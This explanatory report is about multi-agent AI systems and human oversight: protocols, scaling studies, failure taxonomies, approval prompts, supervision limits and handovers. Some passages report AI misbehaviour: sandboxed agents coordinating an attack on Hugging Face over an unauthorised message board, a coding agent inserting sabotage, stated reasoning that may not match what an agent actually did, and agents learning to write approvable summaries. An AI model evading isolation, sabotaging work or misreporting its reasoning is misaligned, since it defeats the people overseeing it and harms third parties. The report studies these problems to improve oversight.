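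The protocol treats the other agent as opaque. When the shop sends a task to the courier's agent, the shop does not receive that agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Companies can therefore cooperate without exposing how their systems work, but they lose observability, one of the three requirements that Johnson and colleagues set for joint work. The shop's orchestrator can see that a task is "completed", but this status means only that the other agent has stopped working, and the answer may still be wrong.

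A2A also has a state for a task that cannot continue without an answer. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists it as "input required" and classes it as an interruption, unlike the completed, failed and cancelled states, which end the task. The task keeps its identifier and history while it waits.

The 28 July 2026 revision of MCP made it simpler for a tool to get a confirmation or a missing detail. Previously, the tool had to hold a connection open until it got an answer. Now it returns a result marked "input_required" with its questions, and the software that called it repeats the original request with the answers attached (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to confirm with the user before its tools create a project that costs money or run a query that deletes data. For slower work, an optional extension called Tasks lets a tool return a task that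 the caller checks later.

Neither protocol ensures that a person gives the answer. The tool receives whatever answer the calling software attaches, which an agent could have written. In A2A, the "user" who must provide input may be the orchestrator that sent the task, as in Feng and colleagues' scheme. If the shop wants a clerk to decide, it has to build that rule into its own software and make sure somebody reads the queue.

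### When a group does better than one agent

The most detailed comparison of these structures comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single agent, independent agents, an orchestrator with workers, peers that debate, and a hybrid in which workers under an orchestrator can also message each other. They did not test a layered hierarchy. With nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, this came to 260 configurations. (One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks.)

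Every structure had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. The equal budget matters because a group usually uses more computing than a single agent, and a single agent given the same extra computing might improve as much. The table shows the average success rate for three of the structures, rounded to whole percentages.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator with workers | Independent agents |
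|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 28% | 17% |

The orchestrated group did 80.8% better than the single agent in finance, and the independent agents did 70.0% worse in PlanCraft. Peers did slightly better than the single agent at web research (35%) and office tasks (66%). The average change across all benchmarks and group structures was −0.3%, and whether adding agents helped or hurt depended on the task.

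A question about a merger is easy to divide among agents. One can study the news and the regulators, another the company's filings, and a third its operations. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a single agent did these tasks one after another, and its search was too shallow and too narrow.

Making a diorite wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite in the grid, and craft the wall. The orchestrated group gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, since the lookup is instant and every agent can already see the inventory.

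The extra conversation also leaves less room for reasoning in each turn. Kim and colleagues matched the arrangements at an average of 4,800 tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). The single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, or about 670 tokens per turn, while the orchestrated group averaged 27.7 turns, or about 170 tokens per turn. An agent can't do much with 170 tokens when it has to keep track of a long chain of moves.

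### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that a group stops helping once a single agent can do more than about 45% of the tasks. They get this number from a regression, which estimates how each factor contributes to success. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236 × b, where b is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the average. The effect becomes negative when b exceeds 0.17, a success rate of about 45%.

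A threshold like this is plausible because a strong single agent leaves little to gain, while the messages between agents still use just as many resources. But the estimate of 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%.

Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding, which seems too strong. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, so they repeated the analysis to account for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The single agent's success rate remained significant, but this mainly shows that every structure does better on easier tasks. The saturation claim depends on how that rate interacts with the number of agents, and the p-value for that interaction rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

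The regression correctly predicted the best of the five structures for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues had held back, compared with 20% for guessing. However, those configurations came from the same benchmarks as the data used to fit it. When they tried three newer models on the web research tasks, the regression predicted each time that the hybrid would do best, but the best structure was always either an orchestrator or a group of peers.

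The results for those three models also suggest that groups can still be useful as models improve. GPT-5.2 rose only from 45% alone to 48% in its best group, but Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The model with the highest score alone gained the least, which fits the 45% rule, although three models on one benchmark aren't enough to establish it.

### Tests since then

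Later work mostly favors a single agent over several when the computing budget is equal. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared the two on questions that require several linked facts, using Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models. The single agent did as well or better. The paper's explanation, from information theory, is that a message about some evidence can't contain more information about the answer than the evidence did, and may contain less.

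That reasoning assumes that one agent could have read and used all the evidence. When there is too much for one agent, splitting it among several may be the only way to cover it. For example, Anthropic reported that a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on its internal research tasks. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) attributes this partly to the extra computing that parallel agents provide. Anthropic used Claude 4 models, which it has since replaced several times.

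*PACE* (2026), which notes that Kim and colleagues' study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, collects several other comparisons. One covered 23 models and 5,500 runs and found that, with equal budgets, debate among agents often did no better than a majority vote over several separate answers. Another found that agents seeking consensus used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as a single agent correcting itself and were no more accurate.

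*Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) tested one of the newest models, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the narrow task of planning electricity systems. The model planned eight systems, both as a single agent and as a group of agents. The group's plans cost slightly more for New York, Mexico and South Africa, and the same for the other five systems.

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the 45% rule in simulated conversations with customers. In the two settings where the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict a gain, the group did worse than the single agent by 13 and 22 percentage points. The user reveals the relevant facts one message at a time, so the orchestrator can't divide the work in advance. The planner also had no access to the other agents' tool descriptions, and a better design might have lost by less. Still, the result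 suggests checking whether a task can be split before considering how good the single agent is.

The best number of agents is less settled. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine and found that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. Their fitted curve predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, though token use does not measure the quality of the result.

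The datastore design mentioned earlier kept improving as the number of agents grew to 128, using a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Agents cite the posts they find useful, which helps others find the important ones. The paper attributes the poor scaling of earlier systems to agents having to read more and more messages. If that is right, the limit of a few agents that Kim and colleagues found came from how those agents communicated, and designers could raise it.

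### How errors accumulate

If each step of a job has a 1% chance of introducing an error and nothing corrects the errors, a 50-step job has about a 39% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). This is true for one agent or several, but a group adds assignments, reports and merges, and each of these steps can also go wrong.

Now suppose that a checkpoint after every ten steps catches 80% of the stretches that contain an error and never rejects a good one, and that the agents redo any stretch it rejects. The finished job then contains an error about 10% of the time, and the agents repeat about four steps on average.

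A single check of the same quality at the end would leave an error about 12% of the time, which is nearly as good. But the agents would repeat 23 steps on average, because they would start over after every failure. So in this example, checking often mainly reduces wasted work. The benefit is larger if a checker reads ten steps more carefully than fifty, which seems likely, or if an early step is hard to undo. For example, if the agents email the customers at step 12, a check at step 50 can't prevent a mistaken email.

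Kim and colleagues tried to measure how far errors spread under each structure. They set the single agent at 1 and report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the orchestrated group.

The figures are estimates, based on records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks on average and single agents failed 53%, so independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. The definition is also hard to reconcile with the paper's count of coordination failures, which is zero for independent agents because they never communicate. In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

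Agents left out something they had already established in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently, 11.2% when they debated and 8.3% under an orchestrator. The hybrid structure had the most coordination failures, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for the orchestrated group. More channels between agents give them more chances to correct each other, but also to misunderstand each other.

### Why a second agent may miss the same error

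The checkpoint calculation assumes that the second attempt's chance of success doesn't depend on what went wrong in the first. Suppose the courier writes 3 April as 04/03 and an agent reads it as 4 March. If the agents redo the work with the same model, it will probably misread the date again, and a checker built on that model may miss the error.

A second checker is much less useful when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. If the second misses 90% of the errors the first missed, 18% get past both, so the firm pays for a second checker that catches few additional errors. Majority voting has the same weakness, because three copies of an agent that misread a date in the same way will agree on the wrong answer.

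Kaddour and colleagues found that one copy of a model was overconfident when judging another copy's work. This is consistent with the worry that copies share blind spots, but it doesn't prove that these two did, since a different model might have been just as overconfident.

A firm could try mixing different models in a group of agents. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed groups on web research. Those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than a group using only the stronger model, and mixed groups of peers scored 2.0 points higher. But most of the mixed groups paired a strong model with a weak one, so lower scores may reflect the weak model's ability. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy but did not count how often two agents missed the same error. A fair test would pair models of similar ability and record which errors each one catches.

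An A2A Agent Card needn't reveal which model an agent runs on, so a shop that hires an outside agent as a checker may be getting another copy of the model it already uses. A check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement is safer. For example, a short program can compare the number of complaints with the number of customers, and the courier can confirm how it writes dates.

### How groups of agents fail

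In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues studied the records of more than 200 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of failures in each category.

| Category | Share of failures | How it could happen at the coat shop |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.77% | The assignment never says which dates to count |
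| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | The worker is unsure whether repeat messages count, but doesn't ask |
| Verification | 21.30% | The orchestrator accepts 300 complaints without comparing them with the logs |

These figures are shares of the failures the researchers found, not the chance that a run will fail. A better final check could catch mistakes from all three categories. But the largest category concerns how people set up the system, so a firm can reduce those failures before any agent starts work by writing clearer assignments and roles.

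*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the researchers later expanded their collection to more than 1,600 runs. They argued that better models would not be enough, because an organisation of capable people can also fail if it is badly structured.

Better models do seem to help, though. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to agents that diagnose problems, and found consistently fewer failures with Gemini 3 Flash than with the two other models it compared. An agent that is unsure what to count can also ask in a standard way, now that both protocols can mark a task as waiting for input, but it first has to recognise that it is unsure.

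Researchers are also trying to detect these failures while the agents are still working. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies breakdowns in discussions between agents and uses the classes for early warnings. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. A firm would also need to know how often such a monitor gives false alarms, because each one takes up the time of a person or another agent.

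### Coordination that nobody arranged

All of these structures rely on channels that a designer intended, but agents may find others. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which each agent worked in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it isolated. The agents were supposed to be independent, but they shared a message board that nobody had authorised and used it over several days to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

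The account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI to prepare it. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports about 1,200 agents on the board between 7 and 13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack.

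No operator had assigned these agents roles or told them to work together. One incident in a hacking test is not enough to tell how often this happens, and agents that count complaints have much less reason to look for such a channel. But a firm that treats agreement among three isolated agents as three independent opinions is relying on their isolation, so it should test whether they can communicate with one another.

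## How people take part in an agent's work, and how well they catch its errors

Even when an agent does most of a job alone, people usually have several chances to correct it. They can shape the plan, answer the agent's questions, approve or refuse particular actions, interrupt the work, and review the result. The same person may be careful at one of these points and careless at another.

Suppose the coat shop's developer asks a coding agent to move the returns records to a new database.

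### Agreeing on a plan

The agent reads the shop's code and proposes to copy the records, compare the totals, switch the website to the new database, and delete the old one. The developer sees this plan before anything has changed, when a mistake is easiest to correct, but she has to know what the plan leaves out. If the warehouse's label printer also reads the old database, deleting that database will stop the labels from printing, and the agent may have had no way to know about the printer.

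Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a "Plan Mode" in which the user can edit the whole plan and must approve it before the agent acts. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, users sometimes tune out repeated requests to approve individual actions, and they most want to use their judgement on the overall strategy.

Users seem to read the plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to permit a single action. But the rejection rate doesn't measure how well users catch errors. The developer might reject a sound plan because she would rather do the work on Sunday, or approve one that breaks the label printer.

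A developer may trust an agent's plan too much once she has approved it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But agents revise their steps as they go. For example, if the totals in a set of records don't match, the agent may repair the records with a script the developer never approved.

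### Answering the agent's questions

Halfway through the copying, the agent finds 60 orders with two refunds each and asks whether to merge them. The developer sees the question and the agent's description of the problem. To answer well, she needs to know that the accounts department reports postage refunds separately. Anthropic wants its agents to look up missing facts themselves and to stop for questions of preference or intent, which only the user can settle.

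Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most detailed figures on how often an agent asks for clarification. It covers Claude Code and the agents that Anthropic's customers build on its models. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but accepts that it may ask needlessly or at the wrong moments.

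The number of questions an agent asks doesn't show whether it asks when it should, because the count leaves out the questions it should have asked but didn't. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were confident in most of their failed fixes, so an agent that stops to ask only when its confidence is low would not stop for most failures like these.

Even a good question from an agent doesn't help if nobody sees it. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in Microsoft's research organisation who run several coding agents at once. The interviewees sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer while they worked on something else. They missed questions and error messages most consistently, even though these needed the quickest response.

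### Approval prompts

In an approval prompt, an agent asks a person to permit one specific action. For example, a developer sees a command that would delete a folder called "returns_old" and chooses whether to allow it. She has to know whether the folder holds a spare copy or the only copy, and the prompt may not show this.

Claude Code users approved 97% of these prompts. A perfect reviewer would have the same approval rate if 97% of the actions were fine, and Anthropic thinks most of them were routine, so the rate alone isn't alarming.

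To test whether people check an agent's commands before approving them, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check did much better on the same commands.

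Two well-known explanations for this kind of result are approval fatigue and automation bias. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person must answer many prompts, most of them harmless. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but it can't easily explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, when they had seen few prompts. Automation bias may account for some of those misses. Some testers may also not have understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs.

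Even the fall may not be entirely due to fatigue. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised when each tester saw the dangerous command. Someone who approves everything without reading gets through more prompts, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start.

It is hard to know how well the result carries over to ordinary work. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and know their files better, so they might catch more. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also published the test to justify a change to its product, which now shows most users far fewer prompts. An independent repeat on people's own projects would be more useful than a larger version of the same test.

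The careless bookkeeper in the earlier example caught 13.6% of wrong payments, the same rate as these testers. If the figures carry over, her check would save $1.70 per invoice at a catch rate of 17%, just covering its cost of $1.50, but only 50 cents at a rate of 5%.

Many people avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can delete files or change a system's settings. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. Part of the reason may be that, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, the user wants the task finished but also has to oversee the agent, so every careful check delays the task.

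Anthropic still recommends that people personally review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if the reviewer is much more attentive than the testers were.

### Interrupting the work

The developer can also watch the agent's commands, code and messages as they appear, and stop it when something looks wrong. Long and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an adult reads about five. The developer can't read it all, so she has to spot trouble at a glance, such as the name of the live database in a command that should use a copy. Even then she may be too late, because a deletion can take less than a second.

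In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving any individual actions in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. People also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops) to about 9%.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by monitoring it instead of approving each step. This is plausible, although other things could raise both numbers. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

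The study also lists the commonest reasons why the agent stopped and why people interrupted it.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
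| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of interruptions supplied context or corrected something. If that share also holds for experienced users, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. These data don't show how many of the other 97% of turns contained an error.

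People also seem to be less involved when the work is harder. For agents that customers built, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the method sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

These data come from a single provider, and the strongest findings concern one product for programmers. Anthropic's own model, Claude, judged how complex the tasks were and why each side stopped. Staff tested its judgements on internal data where they could, but they could not read the customer records because of privacy rules.

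Anthropic shares the earlier objection to requiring approval of every action. It would prefer that regulators ask whether people can monitor the agent and step in. The later test with paid testers supports the objection, but neither study measured how many errors people catch by watching, so the case for monitoring still lacks evidence.

### Reviewing the finished work

When the agent finishes, the developer sees a summary and a list of changes. She can now make checks that were impossible earlier, such as counting the returns in both databases. But she has to know what the right result looks like, and she may be unable to restore lost data if the agent has already deleted the old database.

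People agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own, an effect known as anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Developers likewise assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. If the agent writes the summary, it also influences where a reviewer looks first.

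A warning may not be enough to make people check an agent's work more carefully. Long and colleagues describe a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Software should be easier to review than most work because a developer can run the program and see what happens, but the amount of code can cancel this advantage. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take significant effort. A reviewer who has stopped doing the work herself may also slowly lose the skill to check it.

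### How many agents one person can supervise

The developer may want to run several agents at once. Robotics researchers estimate how many one person can handle with a measure called fan-out, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits to Olsen and Goodrich:

number of agents = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. If each agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, a developer can manage 12 ÷ 3 + 1, or five, agents. While the first agent works, she has time to help the other four for three minutes each.

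This is a best case because it assumes that she is busy for every minute of a 15-minute cycle and that the agents stop one at a time. If all five stop at once, the last one waits 12 minutes and the average wait is six. She may also be slow to notice that an agent has stopped.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, add these delays to the interaction time:

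number of agents = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If an agent waits one minute in the queue and another two before the developer notices it, the number of agents she can manage falls from five to three (12 ÷ 6 + 1). In some research, people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, too, she should take three agents, since four would keep her busy for 80% of the cycle.

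Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for their operators in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had some flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated military drones with one of four levels of software support. Including this waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't realised a drone needed help. This caused 63% of it when the mission changed little and 72% when it changed a lot.

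More automation didn't solve the problem. At the highest level, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, and the predicted number still fell by 36%. At the next level down, the software warned of busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people worked at each level, so the exact differences between levels are uncertain. Still, a supervisor of coding agents could easily make the same mistake with a planning tool.

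The limit also depends on the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier research in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight per person, but found no plateau on some of its own tasks. Designers can time the interactions to get figures for their own system. For *FleetScape* (2026), a system for supervising drones, pilots took about 51 seconds to replan a route and 38 seconds to take manual control, including five seconds to grasp the situation.

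Developers have settled on similar numbers by trial and error. Among the people Long and colleagues interviewed, running three agents at once was most common, though one person had delegated small, separate problems to 20. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) works on three to eight projects at a time and saves the longer jobs, which take an agent an hour or two, for when the developer is distracted. Those jobs have a long neglect time if nothing goes wrong in the first ten minutes.

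The formula estimates how many agents a person can keep working, which may be more than she can check. If the developer cuts her interaction time from three minutes to 20 seconds by approving whatever the agents propose, the simple formula gives a limit of 37 agents. To avoid this, a firm would have to count catching errors as part of acceptable performance and measure whether she catches them.

Long and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested a dashboard that helps developers plan the work, records what each agent does and flags the agents that need attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A study this small could miss a modest improvement, but a developer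 can also know which agent is waiting without knowing whether its code is right.

### Agents as members of a work team

In the studies described so far, each agent had one supervisor. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent shared by a whole team. A large technology company put the agent into more than 20 teams over five months. It could read their chats, documents and bug reports, and could join in without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, deliberately including both enthusiasts and critics. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but separate researchers ran the interviews and the developers saw only anonymised quotations.

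The agent was good at finding things and at routine administration. One engineer shared a design document that got lost in the chat. A month later, a senior colleague asked the agent for a good design document, and it found that one, which he approved. In a channel with 1,500 members, the agent persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread. It also found a software bug using an approach that one participant thought no human would have tried.

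The agent made its worst mistakes because it lacked information about how the teams worked. It treated every file as current, so it reported differences between old and new drafts as errors. One team found many of these comments one morning and lost working time dealing with them. The agent also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs and shared a link to a poster that its author wasn't ready to show. It sent people private messages about their tone, in one case over a sarcastic joke. Some people felt watched and moved sensitive conversations to places the agent couldn't read.

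One participant described a "bystander effect". When somebody asked for help in the chat, the agent responded without helping, and colleagues didn't step in because they assumed that someone was handling the problem. The clerk who approves refunds knows that the job is hers, but when nine people share an agent, each can assume that one of the others is checking it.

Sharing an agent also makes it harder to direct. One participant compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. When this participant told it to respond less often, it would agree, but the participant had no idea where it had recorded the instruction. This falls short of the observability and directability that Johnson and colleagues consider necessary for joint work.

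Several participants wanted the agent to earn its freedom in steps, as a new employee does. One team gave it only low-stakes tasks in its own chat, where people could easily correct mistakes. This approach is difficult because the agent's abilities were so uneven. One participant noted that agents can be excellent at debugging and still get all the social norms wrong, a combination that is rare in people. Teams that follow this approach should therefore extend the agent's freedom one kind of task at a time, because success at filing bugs is weak evidence that it can judge when to interrupt a meeting.

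These are people's own accounts, from a company whose staff are unusually keen to try AI. The study didn't measure time saved or lost, or errors caught, so it can't show whether the teams were better off overall.

### Making review more effective

Mitchell and colleagues collect many remedies from research on automation and AI advice. Their position paper reports no new experiment, so the case for each remedy depends on other evidence.

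One option is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. The agent completes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. The developer might approve the copying, the switch and the deletion as three decisions instead of answering 50 prompts. Anthropic's data give this some support, since users reject plans far more often than single actions and testers missed more problems after many prompts. But a large batch can hide one dangerous line among hundreds of harmless ones. An experiment could put the same dangerous step in a plan, a batch of changes and a single prompt, and compare how often people catch it. Until someone runs it, an irreversible step such as deleting the old database should have its own prompt.

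The reviewer can also record her own judgement before she sees the agent's. The clerk looks at the photograph and writes "refund", "exchange" or "refuse", and only then opens the agent's draft. This prevents anchoring, and the shop can later count how often she changed her mind and check whether she was right to. It takes nearly as long as doing the case without the agent, so it suits disputed refunds better than routine ones. It also needs adapting for work too long to do twice. The developer can't write the whole program in advance, but she can list the systems that must still work afterwards, probably including the label printer.

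A firm can test whether review works by planting known errors in the agent's output, making sure they can't take effect, and counting how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic's test with the dangerous command was of this kind. The share caught is an estimate of d, the catch rate in the earlier rule for deciding whether review is worthwhile. A precise estimate takes many planted errors. If a reviewer really catches 80% of errors, 20 planted ones give an estimate accurate only to within about 18 percentage points, and 100 give one accurate to within about eight. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because a reviewer who is reading and catches an obviously dangerous command may still misjudge a torn sleeve.

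Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Breaks and rotation should help with fatigue. But if Anthropic's figures are typical, restoring a tired reviewer's early alertness would raise her catch rate only from about 5% to about 17%. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's work is approved, which may help more.

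They warn that these measurements are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use them to judge staff. Clerks who know this may learn to spot the planted errors and pay less attention to the rest. Not measuring at all is also risky. If developers train an agent on people's approvals and those people have stopped reading, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that get approved whether or not the work is sound.

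People may also prefer designs that help them less. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may prefer systems that do less to reduce overreliance (accepting an AI system's output when they shouldn't). In Long and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 16 developers preferred the dashboard to their usual set-up, although it gave them no significant gain in control. Staff could therefore catch fewer errors if their firm chooses a review screen by asking them which one they like.

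## How control passes between agents and people, and what goes wrong

A handover passes control over unfinished work from an agent to a person, or back. The person who takes over has to finish the job from wherever the agent stopped, whereas a reviewer can just reject a bad result.

Suppose the coat shop's agent collects each day's refunds into one batch, which the bank pays at six o'clock. On most days the batch holds about 150 refunds. One evening it holds 400, and the agent refers it to a clerk.

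### The parts of a handover

Something has to trigger the handover, and each possible trigger has a blind spot.

| Trigger | How it works for the refund batch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | The agent refers every batch above £20,000 | A small batch full of mistakes |
| Low confidence | The agent doubts that the refunds are right | Mistakes it is confident about |
| An anomaly | The batch holds 400 refunds instead of 150 | Mistakes on a day that looks normal |
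| A person's choice | The clerk opens the batch after hearing of double payments | Anything she isn't watching |

A firm can combine triggers, but each one adds false alarms. After a big sale, for example, 400 refunds may be correct.

The firm must also decide who may start a handover. The National Academies distinguish adaptive automation, in which the system decides when to transfer control, from adaptable automation, in which the person decides. In the few studies that compare them, people generally performed better and were happier when they decided, perhaps because they could prepare for the change. But a busy person may never switch, and some emergencies leave no time to ask. US fighter aircraft have a system that takes over from the pilot when the plane is about to hit the ground, and it has saved several lives. The shop could let either party stop the batch but only the clerk release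 it, since a mistaken release loses money while a mistaken stop only delays the batch by a day.

Next, the clerk needs information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sending the original goal word for word, the progress so far (including failed attempts), the reason for the escalation, the saved state of the work, and suggested next steps. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) adds the full conversation log and a summary of the agent's "thinking process". The clerk should check that summary before relying on it, because Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions. Neither list includes a deadline, but the clerk needs to know that the bank pays at six.

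Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce can all give the person taking over a history or summary of the conversation. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that this doesn't show whether the person has understood the case. To check this, the shop could ask the clerk to type one line about what she thinks is wrong before her controls unlock.

The agent should remain responsible for the case until the clerk accepts it, which here means keeping the batch on hold. Otherwise, the agent may treat its job as finished once it sends the message, leaving nobody in charge until the clerk opens the message and takes over.

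Control may then go back to the agent. Suppose the clerk deletes 250 duplicates and pays two urgent customers by hand. If the agent resumes from its saved state, it could pay the duplicates and pay those two customers twice, so it has to reread the batch and check what she did. CowPilot, a research system that lets users take over web tasks, gives the agent a history of the user's actions when it resumes, according to *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026). Researchers have also begun to measure how often people return control, which *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) calls the "handback rate". A low rate could mean that users distrust the agent or that it was quicker to finish by hand.

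### Whether the person has enough time

A person who takes over can prevent harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time before harm

Suppose the agent alerts the clerk 90 seconds before the bank pays. She takes 20 seconds to notice, 120 to work out what has happened, 30 to decide and 10 to cancel the batch. She needs 180 seconds in total, so the bank pays while she is still working out what happened.

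The clerk needs more than the 90 seconds available to understand the problem, so a louder alarm wouldn't help. The handover could succeed if the agent raised the alert more than 90 seconds earlier, or if a better summary let her understand the problem in under 30 seconds. If the shop can't do either, the agent must first reach a safe fallback state, one it can reach without human help and in which waiting does little harm. Here it can tell the bank to hold the batch. Customers then get their money a day late, but the clerk has all evening to investigate.

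Some work has no safe fallback state until a designer creates one. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving the returns records from one database to another may leave both incomplete, unless the developer has kept the old one running. A person on standby gives no protection if a step has no safe fallback and there is too little time for them to take over.

*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car with a fallback of this kind. The driver lay in a seat reclined to 45 degrees and was sometimes allowed to sleep. To return control, the car raised the seat and sounded a warning for 30 seconds, then stopped. Stopping is usually safer than driving on with nobody in control, though a stationary car on a motorway is also dangerous.

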